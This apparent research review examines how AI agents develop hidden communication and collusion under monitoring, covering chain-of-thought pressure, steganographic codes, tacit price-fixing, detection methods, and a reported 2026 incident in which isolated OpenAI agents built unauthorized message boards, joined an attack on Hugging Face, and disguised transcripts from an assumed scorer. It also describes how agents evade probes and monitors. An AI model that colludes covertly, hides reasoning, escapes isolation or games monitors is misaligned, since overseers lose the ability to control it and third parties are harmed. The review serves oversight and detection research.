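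The reviewer's main reservation is that the training could have suppressed rare statements without changing the overall measure. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those attempts, the model could learn to stop mentioning it while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The affected grader scored only 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the model's training is so extensive that even a small fraction of it may exceed the training in most published experiments. The reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the accident had suppressed such statements.

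Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this affected around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview.

The payoff model would predict OpenAI's null result. The graders could see the reasoning, but it barely affected their scores, so the average penalty for writing something incriminating was close to zero and training put little pressure on the model to stop. The result is reassuring about brief, weak exposure, but it doesn't conflict with the experiments in which a monitor checked for cheating and its verdict was a large part of the reward.

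### Rewarding reasoning that explains the answer

A chain of thought can stay readable even under strong pressure if training also rewards readability. Anwar and colleagues repeated their experiment with an added reward for informativeness, which the model earned when its chain of thought helped to predict its answer. A model that wrote honest-looking reasoning and then gave an unrelated cheating answer would lose that reward.

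The monitor's accuracy stayed high on all three tasks, though it held up less well on the Lean task. The model stopped cheating on the coding task and never started on the mathematics task. On the Lean task it cheated much less than before but didn't stop. Coverage rose to 2.6 on the coding task and 2.5 on the Lean task, and stayed at about 3.3 on the mathematics task.

A model might learn to exploit this reward too. To test that, the researchers trained a larger model and told it what the reward favoured. In one version, they also explained how they calculated the reward. A judge model found explicit attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of cases.

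Because the method's measure of informativeness depends on the model's own probabilities, a private code would earn the reward just as readable text does. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible in theory, but they found that it did not generally happen. This weakness would matter more for communication between agents. For two pricing agents, the equivalent method would reward messages that help predict the receiver's next action, which would discourage decoy messages but could encourage a working code.

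### From one model to two

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, first released in 2024, Yohan Mathew and colleagues studied hidden collusion between separate language models. Schulz and colleagues describe the result as hidden messaging that emerged under RL against a monitor. Skaf and colleagues say that systems of several models began to produce and use hidden codes under pressure from their environment. So reward can lead language models to develop a code that a separate receiver understands, which the experiments on one model can't establish.

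Neither account mentions models trained in the same way without a monitor, so neither shows how much of the hidden collusion the penalty caused.

Schulz and colleagues found that hidden messages are much easier to learn than hidden reasoning. This is a problem for anyone overseeing pricing agents, because an agent needs only to pass on a conclusion, such as the price to charge, which it can work out elsewhere. A single model's difficulty with hidden reasoning is therefore little assurance that two agents would fail to collude.

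The word-list experiments probably err in the other direction, because the same model invented the substitutes and had to understand them. Two copies of one model would probably keep part of this advantage at first, but might lose it as separate training made them different. A direct test would repeat Skaf and colleagues' experiment with a sender and a receiver that learn separately, compare pairs with and without the penalty, and leave both agents free to stop writing.

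## Do hidden channels form without a penalty on open ones?

Agents sometimes set up unauthorized channels even when nobody penalizes their open messages, so the effect of a penalty should be measured against that baseline rate. Suppose an overseer penalizes readable agreements between pricing agents and then finds coded agreements in 12 of 100 episodes. The penalty probably caused most of these if unpenalized agents use codes in only 2 of 100 episodes, but probably caused none if they also use codes in 12.

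Some kinds of agent probably form hidden channels even without a penalty on open ones. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some pairs of language models came to share private meanings in permitted messages with no penalty and no training.

### Notes between isolated agents

A much larger case occurred at OpenAI in 2026. The company intends most of its agents to work in isolation during training and testing, but some found that they could communicate through a shared service that supplied them with software. OpenAI's technical report dates the first deliberate message to May 12. An agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the collection grew into a message board.

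The agents used the service so heavily that it failed on July 4. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials, closed a weakness and rebuilt the service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this repair cleared the message board as a side effect. The leaders of the response didn't know about the board, although another team had seen an agent using it in late May.

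By July 8, agents taking a cybersecurity test had set up a new board on the rebuilt service. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an independent testing organization, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so only a minority used the board. About 700 of the board's users joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

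### Why the agents started communicating

In multi-agent training, OpenAI teaches its models to work with other agents through a collaboration tool. It believes the behaviour began when the models carried this habit over to tasks without the tool. Training then reinforced the behaviour, and OpenAI has since changed its training.

Often, an agent saved the first note in shared infrastructure as a memory aid or to test the system, without meaning it for anyone else. Another agent would notice the note and infer that it was not alone. In biologists' terms, the first note was a cue, and notes became signals when agents started writing them for others to find.

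OpenAI's staff reviewed the chains of thought from one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July activity. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This rise could have happened without a penalty on open messages, because an agent can earn more reward by getting a missing answer from another agent. The agents may also have become more capable during training.

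In the payoff model, these agents had no open channel, so they could either stay silent or improvise a channel. With no penalty, improvising is better whenever the expected benefit, B·q, exceeds the sending cost, k. The benefit probably looked large to agents that were stuck. The cybersecurity test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

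OpenAI's explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by training the same model with and without the collaboration tool, then comparing how often each version leaves notes for other agents when it has no tool. Language models have presumably been trained on a lot of text about message boards, so an impossible task and a shared service might have been enough to prompt the notes.

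Wijk and colleagues couldn't settle this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. They saw only one transcript from before the repair and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. They also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. These agents made errors and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that the investigators don't believe the model deceived them but cannot confirm this.

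### A new place for readable messages

OpenAI describes no penalty aimed at the messages on the July board, and its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the July tests. The agents switched to a different feature of the service after the repair, probably because the repair had closed the old route and not to escape a penalty. Similarly, the length limit in the metals market changed the form of the sellers' messages by removing the alternative.

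The July agents were also new runs, so they weren't returning to a board they remembered. Agents started at least two boards on July 8, about five hours apart, and the agent that started the larger one didn't know about the other. However, OpenAI had trained the agents' model while the first board was in use, so the agents may have inherited a habit of looking for such places.

The messages were abbreviated but readable, mostly clipped English words run together, often with the names of the sender and recipient. Wijk and colleagues found many hard to interpret without context, but other agents often seemed to understand them immediately. The investigators suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

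This shorthand is closer to the "conspiratorial whispers" of Krebs and Dawkins than to a code, though a monitor could easily mistake it for one. In such whispers, a minimal signal is enough because both sides want the same thing. The agents had compressed the files and split them into pieces, which made them unreadable at a glance, but the investigators still decoded about 4,500 of the roughly 5,900 they identified.

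The agents also used cryptography without hiding what they wrote. On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began digitally signing important messages. A signature helps prove who wrote a message but leaves the text readable. At least 19 agents adopted the practice that day, and they sent 429 signed messages. They could probably have encrypted their messages too, and the fact that they didn't suggests they saw little need to keep people from reading them.

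Agents that believed an automated scorer read their transcripts tried to hide how they had got their answers, but they were trying to hide this from the scorer, not from anyone reading the board.

### A convention that spread in the open

The board is an unusually detailed record of agents developing conventions with no penalty on open channels. On July 9, one agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages and announced it on the board, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, created its own and explained to the others how to use it. When it tried to reply to another agent by mailbox, it found that the agent didn't have one yet.

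This second mailbox held 12 entries by July 11. Other agents then began copying the idea, and one of their mailboxes eventually held 124 entries.

The unused mailbox failed in much the same way as a new code in the payoff model. But these agents could explain their conventions in plain language on a board they all read. Agents developing a code under a monitor could not announce it there without revealing it to the monitor. How quickly mailboxes spread is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a covert convention would spread.

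### When a moderator deletes the messages

In another case, a person did target the agents' messages. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx and colleagues (2026) found about 18,000 posts on the public internet by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were working on web research tasks and shared answers, mainly on a small German wiki. Von Arx and colleagues believe these agents were a different group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

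Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that agents began posting links on the dormant wiki on May 24 and that a moderator cleaned them up on June 2. From June 16 the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On June 19 they noticed the moderator was deleting pages, so they made backup copies, and one posted a plain notice saying where to look if a page vanished. Activity stopped on June 22, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down.

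Deleting a message is not the same as reducing the sender's reward, but it could still hurt the agents, because the shared answers helped them finish tasks that seem to have had a time limit. The agents responded by making the messages harder to lose and easier for other agents to find, which also made them easier for the moderator to find. They had only about three days after noticing the deletions, so the effect might have been different if the deletions had gone on longer.

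Reuters found that OpenAI's agents had used more than 10 other websites for unsanctioned communication (quoted in Slashdot, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications*, 2026). People are more likely to discover channels whose messages they can read, so we can't infer from these cases how often agents use unreadable ones.

### Numbers as messages

An overseer might forbid ordinary language instead of trying to read it. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models behave when they can exchange only numbers. Pairs of GPT-4o agents played four simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for one round or ten. In some conditions, the researchers told each agent to communicate by sending ten numbers, but did not assign the numbers any meaning. In others, the agents produced numbers for no stated purpose,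 or the researchers inserted random ones.

The researchers measured how evenly the agents used the different numbers, on a scale from 0 (always the same number) to 1 (every number equally often). In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, with ordinary decimal numbers, the score was 0.39 when agents were told to communicate and 0.96 when they weren't. Random numbers scored 0.98. The pattern was similar in the other games, so the numbers became clearly structured only when the researchers told the agents to communicate.

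A structured message may still mean nothing to the receiver. Buscemi and colleagues' agents mostly repeated numbers from the game's payoffs, so they may only have been restating the rules. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, 0 and 1 made up 82% of the numbers they sent. Liu and Xia shuffled their agents' messages and showed that the receivers were using them, but Buscemi and colleagues report no comparable test.

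The effects on cooperation were limited and mixed. For the ten-round games, the researchers correlated how cooperation changed over time in each condition with how it changed when agents could talk in English. The correlation was 0.49 when agents communicated with decimal numbers and 0.44 when they couldn't communicate. By this measure, the numbers brought the agents' behaviour only slightly closer to that of agents who could talk.

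Buscemi and colleagues doubt that restricting natural language is enough to prevent coordination. The result without communication supports that doubt better than the numerical messages do, because it suggests that much of the agents' behaviour came from the game's incentives. The researchers never penalized English, so the study can't show whether a penalty would have led the agents to develop a numerical code.

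### High prices with no messages

Agents that aren't built on language models can also coordinate tacitly. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated markets in which Q-learning agents repeatedly set prices without being able to communicate. The agents consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others punished it by temporarily cutting theirs, then gradually returned to the high price.

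Agents built on language models reach similar results. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarizes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which such agents arrived at high prices without being told to collude. Small differences in the wording of their instructions substantially changed how far prices rose. To test whether the agents' written reasoning affected their prices, the experimenters inserted concerns about a price war into it, and prices were significantly higher. The agents also tended to follow their rivals' earlier prices. This is good evidence that they kept prices high partly because they expected price cuts to provoke retaliation.

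In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prices depended heavily on the number of sellers. Two agents set up to value long-run profit settled about 22% above the competitive price. Three reached 36%, though more slowly, while four reached 11% and five only 3%. When language models competed with Q-learning agents, prices stayed near the competitive level for 1,000 periods. According to the paper, this happened because the Q-learning agents could not interpret the pricing patterns the language models used to try to cooperate. Tacit coordination may therefore face an obstacle similar to the one a new code faces, since it fails if the other side doesn't respond.

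High prices don't always prove that agents are coordinating. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 agents chose how much to produce, and prices averaged 12% to 32% above the level expected if each firm had made its own best choice. The leading firms had held back output, and all the firms profited. But the agents might just have been bad at working out the best output. The paper argues against this partly by noting that their investment decisions were nearly optimal. However, the same level of investment was best in 99.8% of those decisions, so choosing investment may have been much easier than choosing output.

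Optimizing agents for profit can also strengthen tacit coordination. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) compared ordinary language-model agents with agents whose instructions had evolved through an automated process. The ordinary agents generally kept prices high, but those prices were unstable. The optimized agents held steadier prices, divided profits more evenly and carried the behaviour over to new markets. Selection here acted on instructions rather than on a model's parameters, and it favoured coordination without a penalty on messages.

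### Why a message penalty leaves this route open

In the payoff model, tacit coordination has no sending cost, and a monitor that reads only messages cannot detect it, so its value is B·q at any penalty. The original example assumed that silence is worth 0, which is no longer true when agents can coordinate tacitly.

Suppose B is still 10 and tacit coordination succeeds 30% of the time, which makes silence worth 3. The hidden channel, worth 5 − 0.1C, is then the best choice only for penalties between about 7.1 and 20, instead of 7.1 and 50. If tacit coordination succeeds half the time, silence is worth 5 and the hidden channel is never the best choice, so the agents switch from open messages to tacit coordination at a penalty of 6.25.

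If agents can easily coordinate without a code, a penalty may therefore give them little reason to develop one. It may also achieve less than the overseer hopes. In the second case, a penalty above 6.25 keeps the monitor's log clean, but the agents still coordinate successfully half the time. The example treats messages and tacit coordination as alternatives, although real agents might use a few messages to reach an arrangement and then maintain it through their prices.

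Reading the agents' reasoning as well may not solve the problem. Lee and Park compared what nine language models wrote about their pricing with what influenced it. The most collusive model accurately reported its intention to cooperate, so a monitor might well catch it. But the model whose reasoning best matched the real influences on its prices also charged more than the competitive price. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring the chain of thought is not enough to prevent this kind of collusion.

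*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* points out that regulators face the same difficulty with people. They can't verify what executives were thinking when prices stayed high, so they look at what the companies did.

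## Can an overseer detect a hidden channel from the agents' behaviour?

A monitor that reads every message can still miss a code that only two agents know. Suppose two pricing agents have privately agreed that certain harmless-sounding remarks about the market mean "hold your price". If those remarks appear about as often as they would in honest conversation, the monitor can't detect the code from the text alone. It has to examine what the receiver does with the message, or activity inside the models.

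Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen colluding case a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, gives an upper limit for any monitor that only reads messages:

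*AUROC ≤ ½ + √(ε/2)*

Here ε is the relative entropy between coded and innocent messages, which measures how much their statistical patterns differ. No reader can score above 0.6 when ε is 0.02, or do better than guessing when ε is zero. Earlier work showed that language models sharing a secret key can in theory make ε zero.

### Signalling without listening

A 2019 study by Lowe and colleagues distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. A pricing agent shows positive signalling if it remarks on brisk trade whenever it is about to raise its price. Its rival shows positive listening if it raises its own price because of the remark.

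A pattern in an agent's messages is evidence only of signalling. Lowe and colleagues measured how well an agent's messages predicted its own next action in their smallest games. The score was 0.202 normally, and 0.198 when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. The pattern therefore can't have developed because it was useful. It came from the agents' design, in which the same layers produced both the message and the action. When a separate network produced the messages, the score fell to 0.028.

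The researchers measured listening by changing one agent's message and checking whether the other agent's choice changed. Changing the message made almost no difference in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

### Rewording a message

Liu and Xia shuffled their agents' messages to test whether the agents were listening to each other. Shuffling changes both the wording and the meaning, so it would also detect listening between two honest agents. Denamganaï's October 2026 test changes only the wording. If the wording carries a code, rewording a message should change what the partner does, but not what an uninvolved agent does in the partner's place.

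The test uses logs of the prompts that the agents received. Denamganaï gave the partner's model one of its logged prompts several times and recorded whether it lowered, held, raised or withdrew its asking price. Another language model then reworded the speaker's message without changing its meaning, and the partner's model answered the altered prompt. Denamganaï repeated these steps with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that had the partner's role and the public history but not its private instructions, memory or notes.

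The size of each agent's reaction is the distance between its two sets of choices:

*reaction = ½ × the sum, over all actions, of |share after the original − share after the rewording|*

Suppose the partner holds its price in all five replies to the original message, but holds it once and lowers it four times after the rewording. The distance between the two sets of replies is ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. Replies also vary by chance, so the test subtracts the distance between two sets of replies to the unchanged message. If that distance is 0.2, the partner's reaction is 0.6. If the outsider's reaction is zero, the gap between the partner's reaction and the outsider's is also 0.6.

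Denamganaï ran the test in Agrawal and colleagues' simulated metals market, with three sellers, three buyers and ten hours of trading. Each hour, a seller could send the other sellers one message, which they could read an hour later. The speaker's messages came from a script, while its partner wrote its own messages and set its own prices. If there was a code, the partner's private instructions explained it. Each of the five conditions had ten markets, and each gap below comes from 40 turns.

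| Condition | Gap | 95% interval | Markets flagged by a monitor reading all sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, openly stated intention | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and a code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 | 6 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention that agree | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 | 9 of 10 |
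| Code and stated intention that conflict | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 | same markets |

Rewording affected the partner's choices much more than the outsider's whenever there was a code, and the gap was near zero otherwise. The gap came from changes in the partner's choices. In the first run with a code, rewording moved them by 0.62 and the outsider's by zero.

For comparison, Denamganaï asked a language model whether each market contained collusion. Given only the speaker's messages, the model answered "no" for all 50 markets. It could not have distinguished the code from neutral messages, because the same script produced both. But it also missed the markets where the speaker openly stated its intention, perhaps because one seller discussing its own price doesn't sound like an agreement.

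When the monitor read every seller's messages, it flagged 44 of the 50 markets, including nine with no collusion. The unscripted sellers often talked about price floors. Denamganaï counts those nine as false alarms, though an overseer might want to know about such talk. The monitor never identified the two sellers that shared the code, and it flagged the fewest markets in the condition with a code and no stated intention.

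### What rewording misses

A code can also depend on what the speaker chooses to say. Rewording doesn't change that choice, so both agents react as before and the gap is zero. The test can't detect collusion that doesn't depend on messages. It detected nothing when the sellers shared a bonus and sent neutral messages, and there is nothing to reword when agents coordinate tacitly through prices.

The result also depends on which model the outsider is built on. Copies of one model may share conventions that nobody has to teach them, like the shorthand on OpenAI's July message board. An outsider built on the same model would then understand the code too, which would shrink the gap. Denamganaï suggests adding outsiders built on other models. The test might also flag a harmless private abbreviation, because it detects a private channel regardless of its purpose.

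A gap of zero could also mean that the outsider ignored the messages. Denamganaï checked this in the markets with an openly stated intention by comparing the outsider's choices after different messages. The choices differed by only about 0.05, with an interval that barely excluded zero. This weak reaction doesn't necessarily mean that the outsider failed to understand the messages, because a competitor may understand a message and not believe it.

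The partner followed a code it had been given, and the colluders didn't know about the test. The results therefore provide little evidence about codes that agents develop in training, or about agents that expect the test. Denamganaï acknowledges that expecting the test could let agents defeat it.

### Looking inside the models

An overseer that runs the agents can also inspect their activations, the numbers a neural network computes while producing each word. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognize some property from those numbers.

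Rose, Cullen and colleagues (April 2026) introduced a benchmark for such detectors in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. They trained probes on committees of four agents, two of which had private instructions to steer the vote towards the worse option. They then tested the probes, without retraining, on other tasks, including a blackjack game in which two players had agreed on a way to signal the card count through table talk. The best detection method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four models. Claude Sonnet, which read the transcripts after seeing examples from the committees, caught only 11 of 20 colluding games.

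A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm, because the overseer must pick a threshold and accept the false positives it produces. On six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code review, the best method for one model caught only 38% of colluding runs at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 50 of every 10,000 markets contained collusion, a detector with those rates would flag 19 of the 50 along with about 100 innocent markets, so only about one flag in six would be right. The 38% is itself a rough estimate, because the benchmark has just 36 honest runs of these tasks.

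Agents can also pass their internal states directly to one another, which hides the communication from a monitor that reads only transcripts. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for this channel that learns only from ordinary traffic. It looks for transmitted states that are unusual and that lower the receiver's bids compared with a matched run in which the experimenters blocked or replaced the state. In a simulated auction, its average AUROC was 0.993 for pairs of agents from the same model family and 0.854 for pairs from different families.

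Those figures pool hidden-state collusion with collusion in text. The experimenters also used one fixed code, told the receiver to infer a strategy from the incoming state, and gave the monitor a matched run for each decision, which a real overseer may not have.

In a further test with 25 to 100 bidders, Kaur and colleagues counted only hidden-state collusion. The effect on the receiver's bids alone separated colluding from innocent cases perfectly, while the unusualness of the state scored only 0.50 to 0.67. The test covered few exchanges, but it supports Denamganaï's emphasis on the receiver's behaviour.

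Probes need labelled examples of collusion, which an overseer won't have for a tactic nobody has anticipated. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, instead looked for concepts that two agents represented internally and the others did not. This method scored 0.921 on the committees, against 0.993 for trained probes. Its score fell to 0.519, close to guessing, on tasks that gave agents different roles, because honest agents with related jobs share concepts too.

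They also tested whether the receiver in the blackjack game used the hidden count. When they swapped its internal representations of "hot" and "negative", two labels for the count, the receiver read 57% of negative hands as hot, up from 2%. Swapping the representations of random words had no such effect. This is strong evidence of positive listening, though again for a code that the agents had been told to agree on.

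### An instruction or a decision?

Many of these high scores may reflect the design of the tests. In the committee benchmark, every colluder was instructed to collude and no honest agent was, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested for this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it.

A probe trained in the published way could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A probe also trained on refusers separated them perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction, the note telling refusers to decline, and the private messages from the models' input. It also flagged 59% of cases in which agents received the instruction but never acted on it.

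The timing of the test can also inflate scores. Rose and colleagues scored the committees after the vote, when the outcome was visible. In Mohsin and Rahman's version, a rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option reached 0.990 on successful collusion, but it detected nothing before the vote.

Comparing probes with text monitors can also mislead. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the colluders' option before the vote. Even a classifier given every member's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate, while the best probe caught 86%. The text monitors mostly lacked access to the instruction, so their lower detection rate doesn't necessarily mean they were worse at interpreting their input.

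One of Molinari and Bettineschi's findings has the same problem. Before replying, 86 of 100 colluding agents represented concepts such as concealment or remorse, compared with 33 of the same agents under honest instructions. The instructions differed along with the behaviour, so they could explain some of the difference.

Agents that had learned to collude through reward might have no such instruction for a probe to recognize, so Mohsin and Rahman trained another probe on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen whether to join. With the instruction removed, this probe still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, so the activations contain some trace of the decision. With the instruction left in and a 1% false-positive rate, the best version of the probe caught 45% of collusion attempts.

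They also trained some agents to imitate colluders' replies, so that these agents pursued the goal without being told to collude. The best probe distinguished them from agents trained on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. But at a threshold set on the earlier agents, it also flagged 21% of the groups trained on honest replies. The probe may have been detecting a trace of the colluders' style rather than their goal.

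Collusion that nobody requested is even harder to detect. Rose and colleagues tried their methods on pairs of agents that approved each other's work without being able to check it properly. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best scored 0.73. The researchers couldn't tell whether the agents had colluded deliberately or just judged badly.

### When the verdict affects reward

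The payoff model treats the chance of detection, d, as fixed, but training against the detector could change it. The detection rates above come from agents that had never trained that way.

Suppose colluding agents use one kind of hidden message in 80% of episodes and another in the remaining 20%. A detector catches 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, so the overseer measures a detection rate of 74%. If detection reduces the agents' reward, training may eliminate the first kind and leave the second. The detection rate then falls to 10%, although the detector has not changed. This can happen only if the second kind of message still increases the agents' reward after the penalties for detection.

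An overseer can reduce this risk by keeping one detector out of training and using it only for audits. The partner–outsider test suits audits because it runs on stored logs.

Mohsin and Rahman tested how agents respond to being told about a probe. The probe caught 87% of attempts to collude when agents knew nothing about it, 71% when they were warned about it, and 55% when colluders were also told to evade it. Lowering the detection threshold restored many of the lost detections, because all the agents' scores had shifted down. However, these agents were following a prompt, and Mohsin and Rahman leave training against the probe to future work.

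Experiments that included a monitor's verdict in the reward give mixed results. Anwar and colleagues' text monitor became less accurate when its verdict affected training, but Liu and Xia's closest monitoring still identified nearly all the targets. Whether detection keeps working under training may depend on whether the agents find, through exploration, a message that the monitor misses and the receiver understands.

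Optimization can also favour messages that survive rewording. Denamganaï cites work by Yohan Mathew and colleagues in which models optimized one-bit (yes-or-no) messages against a paraphraser, and the receiver still decoded them correctly more than 90% of the time. Paraphrasing messages throughout training might therefore lead agents to develop the codes that the partner–outsider test is least able to detect.

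*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes testing a detector against colluders that keep changing their code in response to it. The detector would use only observable behaviour, such as messages, timing and tool use. The proposal has no measured results so far. Because the colluders would adapt without any change to their models' parameters, the experiment would not show what happens when the detector's verdict is used in training.

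## How does an overseer differ from an eavesdropping predator?

A detector that agents have trained against is in a similar position to a bat whose prey has changed its call. The animal cases suggest five patterns to expect in monitored agents, and the AI results so far are consistent with three of them.

| What the animal cases predict | Closest AI result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Open signals persist when receivers reward them | Agents on a public wiki made their notes easier to find while a moderator deleted them, but they lost no reward for being noticed | Untested |
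| Private channels cost range or reliability | With a secret key, Bob still understood 96.5% of Alice's messages | Disagrees |
| Enemies follow into new channels | An Eve that could adapt faster than Alice and Bob reduced their reward | Agrees |
| Silence is a common outcome | When every message cost more than a correct answer earned, 18 of 20 pairs stopped sending | Agrees |
| An established convention resists change | None of 40 closely monitored pairs switched to a code based on their secret key | Agrees |

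The disagreement about private channels probably comes from the difference in medium. A katydid's vibrations fade within a few metres, whereas a symbol with a hidden meaning travels as far as any other symbol. A hidden code disadvantages agents mostly while they are learning it.

The last row holds for pairs of small agents, which have to change their code together. In Skaf and colleagues' experiments, a single language model quickly replaced forbidden words, so the row may not hold for agents built on such models.

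### Where the comparison breaks down

A bat hunts frogs by their calls, so it benefits when many frogs call, whereas an overseer wants the agents to stop coordinating. This difference matters most when the signals fade. A bat that hears no frogs goes hungry unless it hunts elsewhere or gets better at finding quiet prey, but an overseer whose monitor detects nothing may conclude that the policy worked. A hidden channel could therefore last longer against an overseer than against a predator.

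An overseer can also detect something and do nothing about it. On June 27, 2026, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to agents using the company's software service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. In the payoff model, d was clearly above zero for those agents, while C was zero.

Copies of a model have the same weights (parameters), which should make covert communication easier to start. Animals of one species also share inherited responses, but two copies of a language model share nearly everything they have learned. GPT-4o agents that invented codes separately could often understand each other, while pairs of different models did worse. In the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues found that some agents formed "exact task teams" with others given the same task.

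A market simulation gives less support to this idea. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) rated collusion between two firms from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Without any restraint, the average score was between 2.80 and 3.20 when both firms ran on the same model, and between 2.93 and 3.60 when they ran on different ones. But these firms could not send messages, and shared weights may matter mainly when agents have a code to learn.

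Language models can also reason about a monitor they have never encountered, whereas a cricket can't respond to a fly that has never reached its island. The agents in the Hugging Face incident read a published paper about their cybersecurity test and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had not implemented that check, but the agents put a lot of work into disguising what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small successful alterations, though OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use.

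This ability doesn't always favour concealment. A warning can deter a language model before anyone enforces it. Some of the agents that found the message board recognized that the others were attacking real systems and refused to take part.

Training is also much faster than reproduction. Kauai's crickets took about five years to fall silent, while the coding model that Anwar and colleagues trained against a monitor started cheating behind honest-looking reasoning after about 400 training steps. Agents can therefore try many more variants before anyone reviews what they are doing. But an overseer who notices in time can, unlike a predator, restore a copy saved before the change, or can withdraw the model altogether. After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model behind most of the activity.

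### Making collusion less profitable

An overseer can often reduce B, the benefit of coordinating, by penalizing the result of collusion instead of the messages, whereas a predator cannot change what a frog gains by attracting a mate.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind. In their simulation, two language models each ran a firm, and both firms made the same two goods. The firms chose how much of each good to produce and tended to divide the market, each concentrating on one good. Some pairs faced no restraint, and others had instructions that banned collusion. For a third group, a program checked the firms' quantities and market shares every round for signs of market division. It issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and it could suspend a firm for five rounds. A firm that went back to competing could earn relief from the penalties.

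Each condition had 90 runs. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without restraint, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with enforcement. In one pairing, GPT-5 Mini against itself, collusion was worse on average under the ban than without it.

The study gives a condition under which sanctions should deter collusion:

*chance of a sanction × loss from the sanction ≥ extra profit from colluding*

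If collusion adds 100 to a firm's profit and the program has a 50% chance of acting, the sanction has to cost the firm at least 200. This is the break-even point of the payoff model, except that d is now the chance of detecting the outcome, which hiding the messages doesn't reduce.

Suppose the overseer detects half of the two pricing agents' successful agreements to keep prices high and fines them 16 each time. The expected fine is 8 per success, which reduces B from 10 to 2. That is just below the roughly 2.1 needed before a penalty on messages can favour the hidden channel.

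The program in the experiment did more than deter firms, however. It took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so firms often showed signs of market division before they changed course. It also penalized much the same signs that the researchers used to measure collusion. Some firms may have learned to stay below the thresholds while still holding back output. Total profit was about 16% lower than for the unrestrained firms, partly because of the fines.

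Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and they leave communication between firms to later work. They knew each firm's costs, so they could calculate how far it would specialize under honest competition. A real regulator usually has to estimate this, and might fine a firm that specializes because it makes one good more cheaply than its rival.

### Paying agents to report each other

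An overseer can also give colluders a reason to betray one another. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten agents that shared a pool of tasks. In each run, two to five of them could collude, either by deferring to each other to take more of the tasks or by physically blocking the other agents.

Every agent paid a deposit on joining. An agent that reported its group before the collusion did any damage received the other members' deposits, so in a group of five with deposits of 1,000 it could gain 4,000. To discourage false reports, the reporting agent also had to stake a deposit of its own, which it lost if the accused agents didn't later behave as it had described.

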